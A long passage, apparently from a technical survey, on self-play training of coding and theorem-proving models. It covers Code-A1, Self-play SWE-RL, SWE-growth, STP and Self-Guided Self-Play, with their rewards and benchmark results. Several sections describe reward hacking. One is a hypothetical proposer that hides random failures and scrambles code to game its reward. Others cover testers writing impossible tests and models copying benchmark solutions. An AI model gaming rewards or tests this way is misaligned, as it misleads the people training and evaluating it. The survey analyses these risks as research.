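Code-A1, published in March 2026, uses separate models for the coder and the tester. Both start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, but each has its own weights and reward. The coder sees only the problem, while the tester also sees one of the coder's programs and is told to find inputs on which it fails. *ATGen* (2025) had already trained a tester against a code generator that supplied progressively harder buggy programs.

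For each problem, the coder writes eight programs, and the tester writes eight sets of five tests for each program. The coder's reward is the share of these tests it passes, averaged with its pass rate on a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. A test is removed from the book once the coder has passed it often enough. Without the Mistake Book, the 1.5B coder's average score was 1.2 points lower, which Code-A1 attributes to the coder forgetting how to avoid old bugs.

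The tester's reward has two equal parts:

$$R_{\text{tester}} = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

*V* is the share of its tests that are valid. *D* measures difficulty. If the Mistake Book has no tests for the problem, *D* equals 1 minus the program's pass rate. If it already has tests, *D* depends on whether the new tests are harder than the old ones. With no old tests, for example, five correct tests earn 0.5 if the program passes them all and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 if it fails two.

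A tester with this goal could exploit it by writing tests that no correct program can pass, such as one that gives 5 as the output for 2 + 2. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test on a ground-truth solution. A valid test must run without an error, differ from the other tests in the set, and predict the right output. If only the prediction is wrong, the system replaces it with the correct output and keeps the test, but the tester loses credit for validity. If all five predictions in the second example had been wrong, the set would have earned only 0.2.

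A test can also be correct but too hard for the coder to learn from. Requiring the tester to predict the output is meant to limit this, because the tester must be able to work out the answer itself. When the researchers removed the requirement, test accuracy fell from 27.1% to 11.2%, but the 1.5B coder's average fell only from 56.95 to 56.59. The requirement clearly made the tester more accurate, but the experiment gives little evidence that it spared the coder tests that were too hard.

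One printed example shows how seeing the program helped the tester. The task is to find all unique triples of numbers with a given sum. The coder's program doesn't skip repeated numbers, but it passes all the tests in the dataset. The trained tester writes a test with the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0, and the program returns the same triple more than once.

### Two models against one

The Code-A1 researchers trained on 9,688 problems for 111 steps and compared their method with two others. One trained a coder on the dataset's own tests. The other used a single model as coder and tester, but did not let it see the programs when it wrote tests. These are the averages over three sets of programming problems:

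| Coder | Before | Dataset's tests | Single model | Two models (Code-A1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but it led the single model by only 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points. Its tester also led on a combined measure of accuracy and bug-finding, by at most 0.4 points.

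The comparison does not measure collusion, because the single model had no opportunity to collude. Code-A1 also differs from the single model in two ways, since it uses separate models for coding and testing and lets the tester see the program. When the researchers hid the program from Code-A1's tester, the 1.5B coder scored 55.00, slightly below the single model's 55.88. Separate models therefore brought no benefit by themselves at this size. The benefit came from letting the tester see the program, and nobody tested whether a single model could have used that information just as well.

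Continual adaptation may also matter less than the design suggests. The researchers took tests from the trained tester, froze them, and used them to train a new 1.5B coder. It scored 56.75, only 0.2 points below the coder that had trained against a changing opponent. With the dataset's tests, the score was 56.23. (The Code-A1 paper calls the dataset's tests human-annotated, but the paper that introduced the dataset, KodCode, describes it in its title as synthetic.)

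The Code-A1 paper also reports that its 7B model scored 70.72, compared with 68.05 for CURE's 14B model, but cautions that the two methods started from different models. Code-A1's starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, already scored 68.35 before training, slightly above CURE's result, so the comparison shows very little about the two methods.

Unlike CURE, Code-A1 requires a complete ground-truth solution for every problem. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests that agreement among several programs might replace these solutions.

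### Training without ground-truth tests

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, February 2025) introduced Sol-Ver, a system that already relied on agreement, four months before CURE. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the problems, programs and tests. It produced 103,280 problems, using snippets of open-source code for inspiration and templates from the training sets of existing benchmarks.

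For each test, the model generated an input and took a majority vote on the expected output. If any program passed all the tests for a problem, the system treated that program and the tests as correct. The model first learned to imitate these examples, then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to prefer the accepted ones. Lin and colleagues ran this cycle three times.

To keep the tests from being too easy, the system chose ones that exercised as many branches of the program as possible. It also chose tests with different expected outputs, because a program that always returns `True` would pass any set in which every expected output is `True`.

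| Measure | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs correct, MBPP (simple functions) | 38.60% | 40.80% | 40.80% | 41.00% |
| Programs correct, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 18.23% | 25.97% | 26.38% | 27.24% |
| Expected outputs correct, MBPP | 42.68% | 49.50% | 51.01% | 51.76% |
| Expected outputs correct, LiveCodeBench | 20.14% | 37.09% | 40.65% | 41.50% |

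Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, as it did for R-Zero's Qwen models. The tests improved more than the programs. In one example, the tester had to convert 3,781 seconds to whole minutes. It answered 3 after the first iteration, 61 after the second, and 63, the correct answer, after the third.

Before training, the tests were so unreliable that using them to choose among several programs lowered accuracy on MBPP from 38.6% to 35.0%. Lin and colleagues could still train on them because the agreement rule accepted only programs that passed every test. In the first iteration, only 45% of the problems had such a program. Accepting programs that passed any of the tests doubled the number of training pairs but lowered accuracy on MBPP after the first iteration from 40.8% to 36.0%.

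Like R-Zero's votes, this agreement can't reveal a shared error. If every test in the earlier example had ignored duplicates, program C would have passed them all and entered the training data as a correct solution. *CoSPlay* (2026), a method that improves programs and tests together without training the model, calls such a match "spurious Code-UT coupling" and includes a step to break it.

ZeroCoder also works without ground-truth tests, but it takes its problems from an existing collection. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight sets of tests, and a selection rule uses the pattern of passes and fails to decide which programs are probably right. Fan and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on that rule. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored between 35.1% and 39.8% with four rules, compared with 34.7% before training. When they trained only the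 coder, the score fell to 32.9%, or to 31.1% if the tests were also fixed in advance.

A rule could also become less accurate during training, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. Each rule depends on assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, which can stop being true as the model changes. They therefore adjusted the rule before every step, using ten problems with ground-truth solutions and tests. These problems also provided some direct rewards. The model reached 42.2% with those ten problems, compared with 43.2% when it had ground truth for every problem.

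## Self-play SWE-RL: one agent plants bugs and the other repairs them

A working software project already contains code and tests that the code passes. If a model breaks the code, some of those tests will fail, and the original code is a known solution. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this to build a self-play system in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. The group, most of them at Meta, first released the paper in December 2025. The same language model plants a bug in a real project as the proposer and repairs it as the solver.

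### What the proposer hands in

The proposer works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds a project's code and the software it depends on. It has a command line and an editor. Nobody tells it how to run the project's tests or which programming language the project uses, so it has to explore. It then submits five files:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Test script | Runs a selection of the project's existing tests |
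| Parser | Turns the raw test output into a pass or fail for each test |
| List of test files | Names the files that the system restores before it judges a repair |
| Bug patch | Changes the code so that some tests fail |
| Test-weakening patch | Changes the tests so that they no longer catch part of the bug |

Suppose a project has a cache that should discard its oldest item when full. Among other edits, the bug patch deletes the lines that do this. The test-weakening patch then removes the test line that checks whether the oldest item is gone. The project's tests now miss the bug, which is also why many real bugs survive.

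The system accepts the task only if it passes seven checks, most of which involve running the code:

| Check | Bad task it excludes |
|---|---|
| Every listed test file exists in the original project, and the list covers every file that the weakening patch touches | One judged by tests the proposer invented, or by tests that are still weakened |
| The parser gives a result for each test | One whose results the system can't read |
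| On the original code, more than a set number of tests pass | One with a broken test command or too few tests |
| The bug patch changes at least a set number of code files | One with too narrow an edit |
| At least a set number of passing tests now fail | One whose edits break nothing that the tests cover |
| Some of the failing tests pass after the weakening patch | One whose weakened tests have nothing to do with the bug |
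| Restoring any single changed file makes at least one failing test pass | One padded with irrelevant edits |

Wei and colleagues call the last check inverse mutation testing. It reverses ZeroCoder's mutation testing by using the tests to determine whether each alteration to the code matters.

This check also excludes some good tasks. Suppose the bug patch removes a function from one file and the call to that function from another. Restoring either file alone may not make any test pass, because the feature needs both. The check would then reject the bug, although a repair that has to connect two files is useful training.

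### What the solver sees

The solver receives the broken project with its weakened tests. Its instructions contain the weakening patch in reverse, which in the example adds back the missing line about the oldest item. The solver also gets a fixed message that someone is improving the tests and that the current code doesn't pass them. The system deletes the project's version history, where the solver could otherwise look up the original code.

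The bug has no description in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues tried having the model write one, but the descriptions tended to copy the test changes, contradict themselves, and converge on the same patterns.

When the solver submits a repair, the system rebuilds the broken project and applies the repair. It then restores the listed test files to their original versions, so editing them doesn't help the solver, and runs the test script. The repair succeeds only if every test passes. The solver could still write code that passes the tests it was shown without restoring the general behaviour. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they list the lack of hidden tests as a limitation.

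A failed repair can become a new task. Suppose the solver makes the cache discard its newest item instead of its oldest. The system applies this faulty repair to the broken project, and the solver must fix the result in a new attempt with the same tests. Wei and colleagues call the result a higher-order bug. It contains the kind of mistake a programmer might make, whereas a bug made only by deleting code mostly gives the solver practice at rebuilding what is missing. The system doesn't turn failed repairs of higher-order bugs into further tasks, since these would probably resemble bugs it already has.

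### The two rewards

The solver earns 1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failed one. It normally attempts each bug eight times. If *s* is the solve rate, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward |
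|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

For valid bugs, this reward is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The average reward is therefore highest at the same difficulty, when the solver repairs the bug about a quarter of the time. A valid but useless task earns only 0.2 more than an invalid one here, compared with a full point more in the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

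Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough proposer could earn the highest average reward without teaching the solver anything. It could hide a line that makes the program fail at random three times out of four, and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver never finds the line. Each attempt would then have a one-in-four chance of succeeding, whatever the solver did. Banning random numbers would not prevent this, because the proposer could compute an unpredictable result from the text of the solver's code.

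A less deceptive strategy would be for the proposer to settle on one kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty. With long multiplication, for example, it could just add digits as the solver improved. These strategies are theoretical, but because of them Wei and colleagues would rather keep the proposer close to its original instructions and end training before it discovers its best strategy. This is an unusual conclusion for work on self-play, since in Go more self-play should bring a player closer to perfect play.

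### Gains over 150 steps

Training started from a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet had reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps, its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, which are meant to be more complex. Both benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so some of what the model learned about repairing code carried over to a different form of request.

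The baseline used the same containers and training settings but learned from issue descriptions that people had written or curated, together with the matching tests. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. This is a stronger result than beating an untrained model, especially as the baseline trained on tasks that looked more like the benchmarks. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, which is small beside a gain of 10.4 points but large enough to matter when comparing two trained models.

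They also compared three ways of asking the proposer for bugs. The model improved with all three, but a plain request to introduce bugs worked worst, because the proposer tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. Mixing that instruction with a second one, to search the project's history for past fixes and undo them, worked best.

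Training only the proposer made the model worse at repairs. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, helped less than full self-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that the bugs need to change as the model learns. But the solver-only model also got no practice planting bugs, which involves finding tests, running them and working out what the code does. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this practice from the benefit of changing bugs. In Code-A1, where the coder did not write tests, freezing the tests made almost no difference.

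The solve rate contributed very little to the proposer's training. The results were almost as good when the proposer received a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. Wei and colleagues think a single noisy number from eight attempts contains too little information about what the proposer should change. Training the Absolute Zero proposer had also helped only a little. The contribution of the higher-order bugs is unknown because none of the ablations removed them.

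Wei and colleagues report that they could not scale training further because it became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They name several possible causes, including the settings, the length of the tasks and self-play itself.

### Faults in the benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested features that the description left out. The commercial models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some problems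 or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Both benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used are therefore faulty.

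This undermines their absolute scores more than the comparison between them. The self-play model and the baseline started from the same model, so they had seen the same benchmark problems before training, and both were graded on the same faulty tests. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also focused on problems that a strong model often failed, and a 32-billion-parameter model would probably fail many of those before and after training.

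Still, the faults could favour one kind of training. The baseline learned from issue descriptions and separate tests, which may have taught it to guess requirements that a description omits. But OpenAI found tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose tests accept incomplete fixes, and a solver trained to satisfy visible tests might produce more such fixes. A small lead on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that self-play beats training on human-written issues. It is much harder to attribute the improvement over the starting model to these faults.

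### What the repository supplies

Wei and colleagues describe their system as needing no issue descriptions or test commands from people, but it does need projects that contain a great deal of human work. Programmers wrote the code that serves as the reference solution and the tests that specify the task and check the repair. The most effective way of planting bugs relies on the history of the programmers' past fixes. Someone also had to install each project in a container with everything it needs to run.

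The system avoids the worst problem of R-Zero, whose answer key became less accurate as training went on, because the original project still passes its tests however much the model changes. Wei and colleagues also argue that real projects give the model more to learn. A person who could use only a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python, but would learn none of the knowledge stored in real software.

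The same dependence limits the tasks, because a planted bug must break an existing test. The proposer can't set a task about untested behaviour or ask for a new feature. If the tests are incomplete, a repair can pass without restoring everything the bug removed. Variety among projects also seems to matter. Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 23 projects that also appear in the benchmarks, using versions from before the benchmark problems, and it did no better than when it trained on a larger number of other projects.

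### Do planted bugs resemble real ones?

The checks establish that a bug exists and that the tests can detect it. Choi, Kaya and colleagues write in *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* that unit tests "certify correctness but not realism". Wei and colleagues concede that bugs made by deleting code are less natural than those in public projects, where code rarely has whole parts missing. They offer the higher-order bugs and the reversed fixes as remedies, but did not measure how closely any of their bugs resemble real ones.

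The best measurements come from Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 either plant a bug deliberately or try to add a feature without breaking anything. In the second case, they recorded a bug whenever an existing test failed. They then trained Qwen3-32B to imitate successful repairs, starting from a version that had already been trained on other bug collections and scored 49.87% on SWE-bench Verified.

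| Measure | Real problems in SWE-bench Verified | Planted bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines changed, on average | 5.6 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Qwen3-32B's score after further training | not applicable | 49.87% | 51.93% |

The planted bugs brought no improvement, while the accidental ones added about 2 points. When a language model sorted the bugs by type, the planted ones fell into a few categories, mainly mistakes in tracking stored information and unintended changes to shared data. The mix of accidental bugs was closer to that found in human-written code. Sonwane and colleagues conclude that accidental bugs are more realistic.

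Their evidence is mixed. The instructions for planting bugs suggested shared data and stored state as places to look, so the clustering may partly reflect those instructions. The planted bugs are much closer in size to the real problems than the accidental ones are, which include an entire new feature. The training benefit also depended on the model. Imitation learning on the same accidental bugs lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 41.13% to 40.40%, although reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.20%.

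The gains Wei and colleagues report show that bugs can teach useful skills even when they don't look like real ones. But rewarding a proposer only for difficulty doesn't encourage it to plant bugs that resemble the mistakes people make. The higher-order bugs have an advantage here because they come from the model's attempts to write correct code.

### SWE-growth adds a frozen teacher

When the solver fails every attempt, Wei and colleagues' reward treats the bug as nearly worthless. The original code proves that a repair exists, but the solver may have too little information to find it, or the bug may be too hard. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a second model, the teacher, to tell these cases apart. The teacher also attempts the bugs but does not learn.

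They first measured how often self-play wastes its attempts. Their solver, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, tried to repair 63 planted bugs four times each. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, so GRPO could learn from only the remaining 13. The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is similar in size to the solver and repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once.

In each round of SWE-growth, the proposer plants bugs and the solver attempts each one four times. The teacher then makes four attempts at every bug that the solver failed to repair at least once. If the solver never succeeded and the teacher succeeded at least twice, the solver trains on the teacher's successful repairs. The solver then tries the bugs again and trains with GRPO on those it now repairs sometimes, but less often than the teacher. The proposer receives a reward of 1 for any bug used in either kind of training,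 and 0 for a valid bug used in neither. The last column shows the reward that Wei and colleagues' formula would give for the same solve rate.

| Solver's successes | Teacher's successes | Use in training | Proposer's reward | Under the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 or 1 of 4 | none | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | demonstrations | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | none | 0 | 0.1 |
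| 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | GRPO | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 of 4 | no attempt | none | 0 | −0.8 |

The teacher's success therefore turns some bugs that the solver never fixes from the worst valid proposals into the best. The proposer loses up to 1 point for an invalid proposal.

Liang and colleagues started from 101 real issues and compared several methods, including their own version of Self-play SWE-RL. TerminalBench 2.1 is a set of command-line tasks unlike those used in training.

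| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Imitating the teacher on 6,805 existing tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play SWE-RL with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

SWE-growth did best on both tests, but its lead over plain imitation on SWE-bench Pro was less than a point, and scores varied by about a point between evaluation runs. Its lead on TerminalBench was larger, and more interesting because plain imitation slightly lowered the score on that test.

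The comparison provides little evidence about Self-play SWE-RL at its original scale. One round of SWE-growth trained the solver on 36 examples and nine groups of attempts, in 14 updates, while Wei and colleagues ran 150 much larger steps on 512 processors. Before self-play began, SWE-growth's solver also learned to imitate successful repairs by Kimi K3, another outside model. Without that preparation, it scored 30.5% on SWE-bench Pro.

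Much of the benefit seems to come from demonstrations and from choosing bugs with mixed results, and less from comparing the solver with the teacher. When GRPO used every bug with mixed results, regardless of the teacher's success, the score after the final round was 31.0% instead of 31.7%.

The new reward also made the bugs easier. The solver repaired 8.7% of an untrained proposer's bugs in all four attempts, compared with 24.0% of a trained proposer's. The share that the teacher repaired every time rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. A proposer whose reward depends on the teacher succeeding gains less from making bugs obscure, but more of its bugs are too easy for the solver to learn from.

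A teacher does not have to be stronger than the solver to improve it. Qwen3.5-9B solved slightly fewer SWE-bench Pro problems than the untrained solver, yet one round with it as teacher raised the solver's total from 195 to 208 of 688 problems. Of those 208, 25 were problems that neither model had solved before. Some of these are probably luck, because a model whose answers vary randomly solves a partly different set of problems each time, though Liang and colleagues take them as a sign that the solver grew beyond both models. In the run with the stronger teacher, the solver solved 65 problems it had failed before and failed 44 it had solved before.

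## Self-Guided Self-Play: a long run in theorem proving

Self-play has its most reliable verifier in formal mathematics, where the task is a precise statement, the answer is a proof, and a program checks every step. By comparison, R-Zero's majority vote can be wrong, and a software project's tests can miss part of a bug. If a solver stops improving in formal mathematics, the cause must therefore lie almost entirely in the tasks or the training method.

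Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results already established.

Lean also makes the proposer's job easier, because the proposer can state a theorem without supplying an answer or a test. If the theorem is false, no attempted proof will pass, and the proposer gets no reward.

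### What the checker leaves open

The kernel can contain errors. A release note from Lean (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed in July 2026. The error let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have cheated in simpler ways.

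Faulty statements are a more ordinary problem. LeanWorkbook, a collection of statements translated from everyday mathematical language, includes the claim that if a whole number equals its own square, the number must be 1. Zero also equals its own square, so no proof exists. A statement's premises can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and the proof teaches little. Lean's kernel checks only the proof, so *ProofGate* (2026), an audit of published Lean provers, separately checks whether a proof is genuine, whether the statement expresses what its author meant, and whether the problem has any content.

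### The predecessor, STP

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) introduced the Self-play Theorem Prover, the closest predecessor of Self-Guided Self-Play. Dong and Ma also worked on Self-Guided Self-Play. In STP, one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, its proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) used in the proof, then writes a related theorem. In one example, it started from 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)², for *x* between 0 and 1, and proposed that 1 + *x<sup>n</sup>* ≤ (1 + *x*)<sup>2*n*</sup> for every positive whole number *n*.

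The solver attempts each new theorem 32 times. STP then trains the proposer to imitate the theorems that the solver proved at least once but in at most a quarter of its attempts. The solver's proof must also use the given lemma, which keeps the new theorem close to the old one.

Dong and Ma did not rely on difficulty alone to select theorems. They calculated the ratio of each theorem's shortest proof length to its statement length and discarded the fifth of the theorems with the lowest ratios, since a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. They also weighted the remaining theorems so that their topics resembled those of the problems still unproved. They expected the proposer to drift toward a single kind of theorem without this weighting.

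STP ran for 48 iterations, starting from a DeepSeek model that could already write Lean proofs. It generated 3.6 million theorems and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end, it had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook. The best earlier result was 13.2%, from expert iteration, a method that alternates between attempting a fixed set of statements and training on the successes. On miniF2F, a separate test of school-level problems, STP proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version of the model.

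STP proved 28.5% of the statements, but many of the rest were probably unprovable. Dong and Ma read 20 randomly chosen statements that STP had failed to prove and judged 13 of them unprovable as written. From this sample they estimated that the highest possible proof rate was between 38.7% and 68.5%. By that estimate, STP had proved between about 40% and 75% of the provable statements.

A further experiment, with a different proof checker, Isabelle, shows why self-set theorems helped. At one point in training, only 131 of the solver's 2.5 million attempts at the remaining LeanWorkbook statements had succeeded, which left expert iteration with almost no new proofs to train on. But the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's theorems, so these always supplied new proofs.

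### Starting from the theorems the solver cannot prove

In April 2026, Bailey, Wen and colleagues introduced Self-Guided Self-Play in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Unlike STP, which starts from theorems the solver has already proved, their system starts from ones it has not. They chose a fixed set of hard problems and tried to prove as many of them as possible.

The set contains 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school mathematics to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues drew them from a large collection of automatic translations into Lean. They removed problems that earlier provers solved easily and any whose negation a prover could prove. They then picked 5,000 at random and had GPT-5 mini remove those it judged impossible. Its judgement is fallible, so some impossible targets probably remain, and the highest possible score is unknown.

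The system has three roles, each starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that DeepSeek had trained extensively on Lean. The solver and the proposer then train as separate models. The third, called the guide, judges the proposer's theorems and does not change during the run. A round proceeds as follows:

1. For each target without a proof so far, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be easier to prove and useful for proving the target.
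2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target, including those it has already proved, and eight at every new theorem. Lean checks them all.
3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and gives it a score.
4. The solver trains on its successful proofs, and the proposer trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the guide's score.

The solver can't cite the new theorem when it attempts the target, so it benefits only if practice on the easier problem makes it better at the harder one.

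### A reward with two factors

The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first factor measures difficulty. If *s* is the solver's solve rate on the new theorem, then

$$R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is among the highest 30\% in the round} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Apart from the rule about the highest 30%, this is the Absolute Zero reward.

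For the second factor, the guide rates three things. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5. The complexity of the conclusion runs from 0, for a single clear claim, to 4, for a tangle of unrelated clauses. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains premises that its proof doesn't need, and 0 if it contains none. The score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

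except that a complexity of 3 or 4 reduces it to zero. The highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the solver has not yet proved that *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ ≥ 3*abc* for positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. A useful step is the simpler inequality *a*² + *b*² + *c*² ≥ *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, because multiplying the difference between its two sides by *a* + *b* + *c* gives the difference between the two sides of the target. The table compares four theorems that the proposer might write, using invented solve rates and guide ratings.

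| Proposed theorem | Solved | *R*<sub>solve</sub> | *R*<sub>guide</sub> | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² + *c*² ≥ *ab* + *bc* + *ca* for all real numbers | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 6 |
| The same, with the needless premise that all three are positive | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 | 5.25 |
| "*a*² + *b*² + *c*² ≥ *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, or *abc* = 7, or *a* < *b*⁵ − *c*, or *b* = 2*c*" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 (too complex) | 0 |
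| *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

Before training the proposer, the system rescales the rewards in each round so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

The third theorem shows why the guide is needed. A reward for difficulty alone would give 0.875 to the chain of alternatives and only 0.75 to the clean inequality. The last theorem shows that the guide's score would be a poor reward by itself, since a trivial and irrelevant statement still gets 3 points for being tidy. A harder statement unrelated to the target would get 4, half the maximum.

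### Two hundred rounds

The main run generated over 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and went through the target set more than 230 times. Bailey and colleagues describe it as much longer than earlier self-play runs. It had many more rounds than STP, but STP generated more tokens, 51.3 billion, spread over a far larger set of statements.

The measure of progress is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets for which Lean has accepted at least one proof at any point in the run. This rate cannot fall, even if the solver can no longer prove a target it once solved. But the solver's pass@8 on the targets also rose steadily, so the improvement was not just an accumulation of occasional lucky proofs.

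For a baseline, Bailey and colleagues tried three ways of training the solver on the targets alone and tuned the learning rate of each. The best was a simple method they call REINFORCE<sup>1/2</sup>, which makes the solver's correct proofs more likely and skips any problem the solver already proves in more than half its attempts. With this form of ordinary reinforcement learning, the solver proved 1,977 of the 3,323 targets (59.5%) in 4 million attempts.

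Self-Guided Self-Play stayed ahead of this baseline throughout and passed the baseline's projected ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After about 1 million attempts, it also overtook STP, which Bailey and colleagues reran on the same targets. Of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved, self-play eventually proved almost 10%. This last comparison somewhat favors self-play, which had 8 million attempts to the baseline's 4 million. The baseline also scores zero on these targets by definition, though a second run might have proved a few of them by chance.

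After 200 rounds, or 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter system had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues include the large model only for comparison. The small solver made 1,600 attempts at every target and trained on its successes along the way, so the result shows what a long run can achieve with a small model on a chosen set of problems. It doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover, because the two models weren't given the same number of attempts at problems that neither had practised.

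If practice on easier theorems leads to a proof of the target, the solver should have more such practice shortly before it succeeds. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 targets the system proved and found that the solver trained on a target's related theorem in a growing share of rounds as the target's first proof approached. This is consistent with the related theorems helping, but the proposer was also getting better at writing suitable theorems throughout the run, which could produce the same trend.

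### Estimating the ceiling

To estimate where the gains would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the cumulative solve rate:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the number of attempts, *R<sub>C</sub>* is the solve rate after *C* attempts, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the solve rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. At *C*<sub>mid</sub> attempts, the solve rate is halfway between *R*<sub>0</sub> and *A*. *B* sets how sharply the curve rises.

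Take a curve that starts at 50% and has a ceiling of 67%, with *C*<sub>mid</sub> at 1 million attempts and *B* equal to 1. It reaches 58.5% after 1 million attempts, 62.8% after 3 million and 65.3% after 9 million. Most of the later computation buys very little, and the last stretch below the ceiling lies outside any run that a laboratory could afford. (These values are invented. The fits to the real runs also leave out the first 100,000 attempts, when the solve rate rises unusually fast.)

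The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play is 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues describe as 7% higher than the baseline's. They do not say whether this means percentage points, which would put the baseline's ceiling at about 60%, or a relative increase, which would put it at about 63%. The baseline reached 59.5%, which is consistent with either.

To test the fit, Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data, which lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. They also refitted the curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, and the resulting ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about any difference smaller than that. This figure probably understates the uncertainty, because all 100 fits use points from a single run and don't measure how much the ceiling would change if the training were repeated with different random choices. The advantage over ordinary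 reinforcement learning is several times larger than 1.1%, but some of the differences between versions of the system are not.

### Removing the guide

Bailey and colleagues retrained the system with one or more parts missing:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer frozen, so the guide has no effect | Below the version without a guide, above the baseline |
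| No guide, and the proposer does not see the targets | No better than the baseline |

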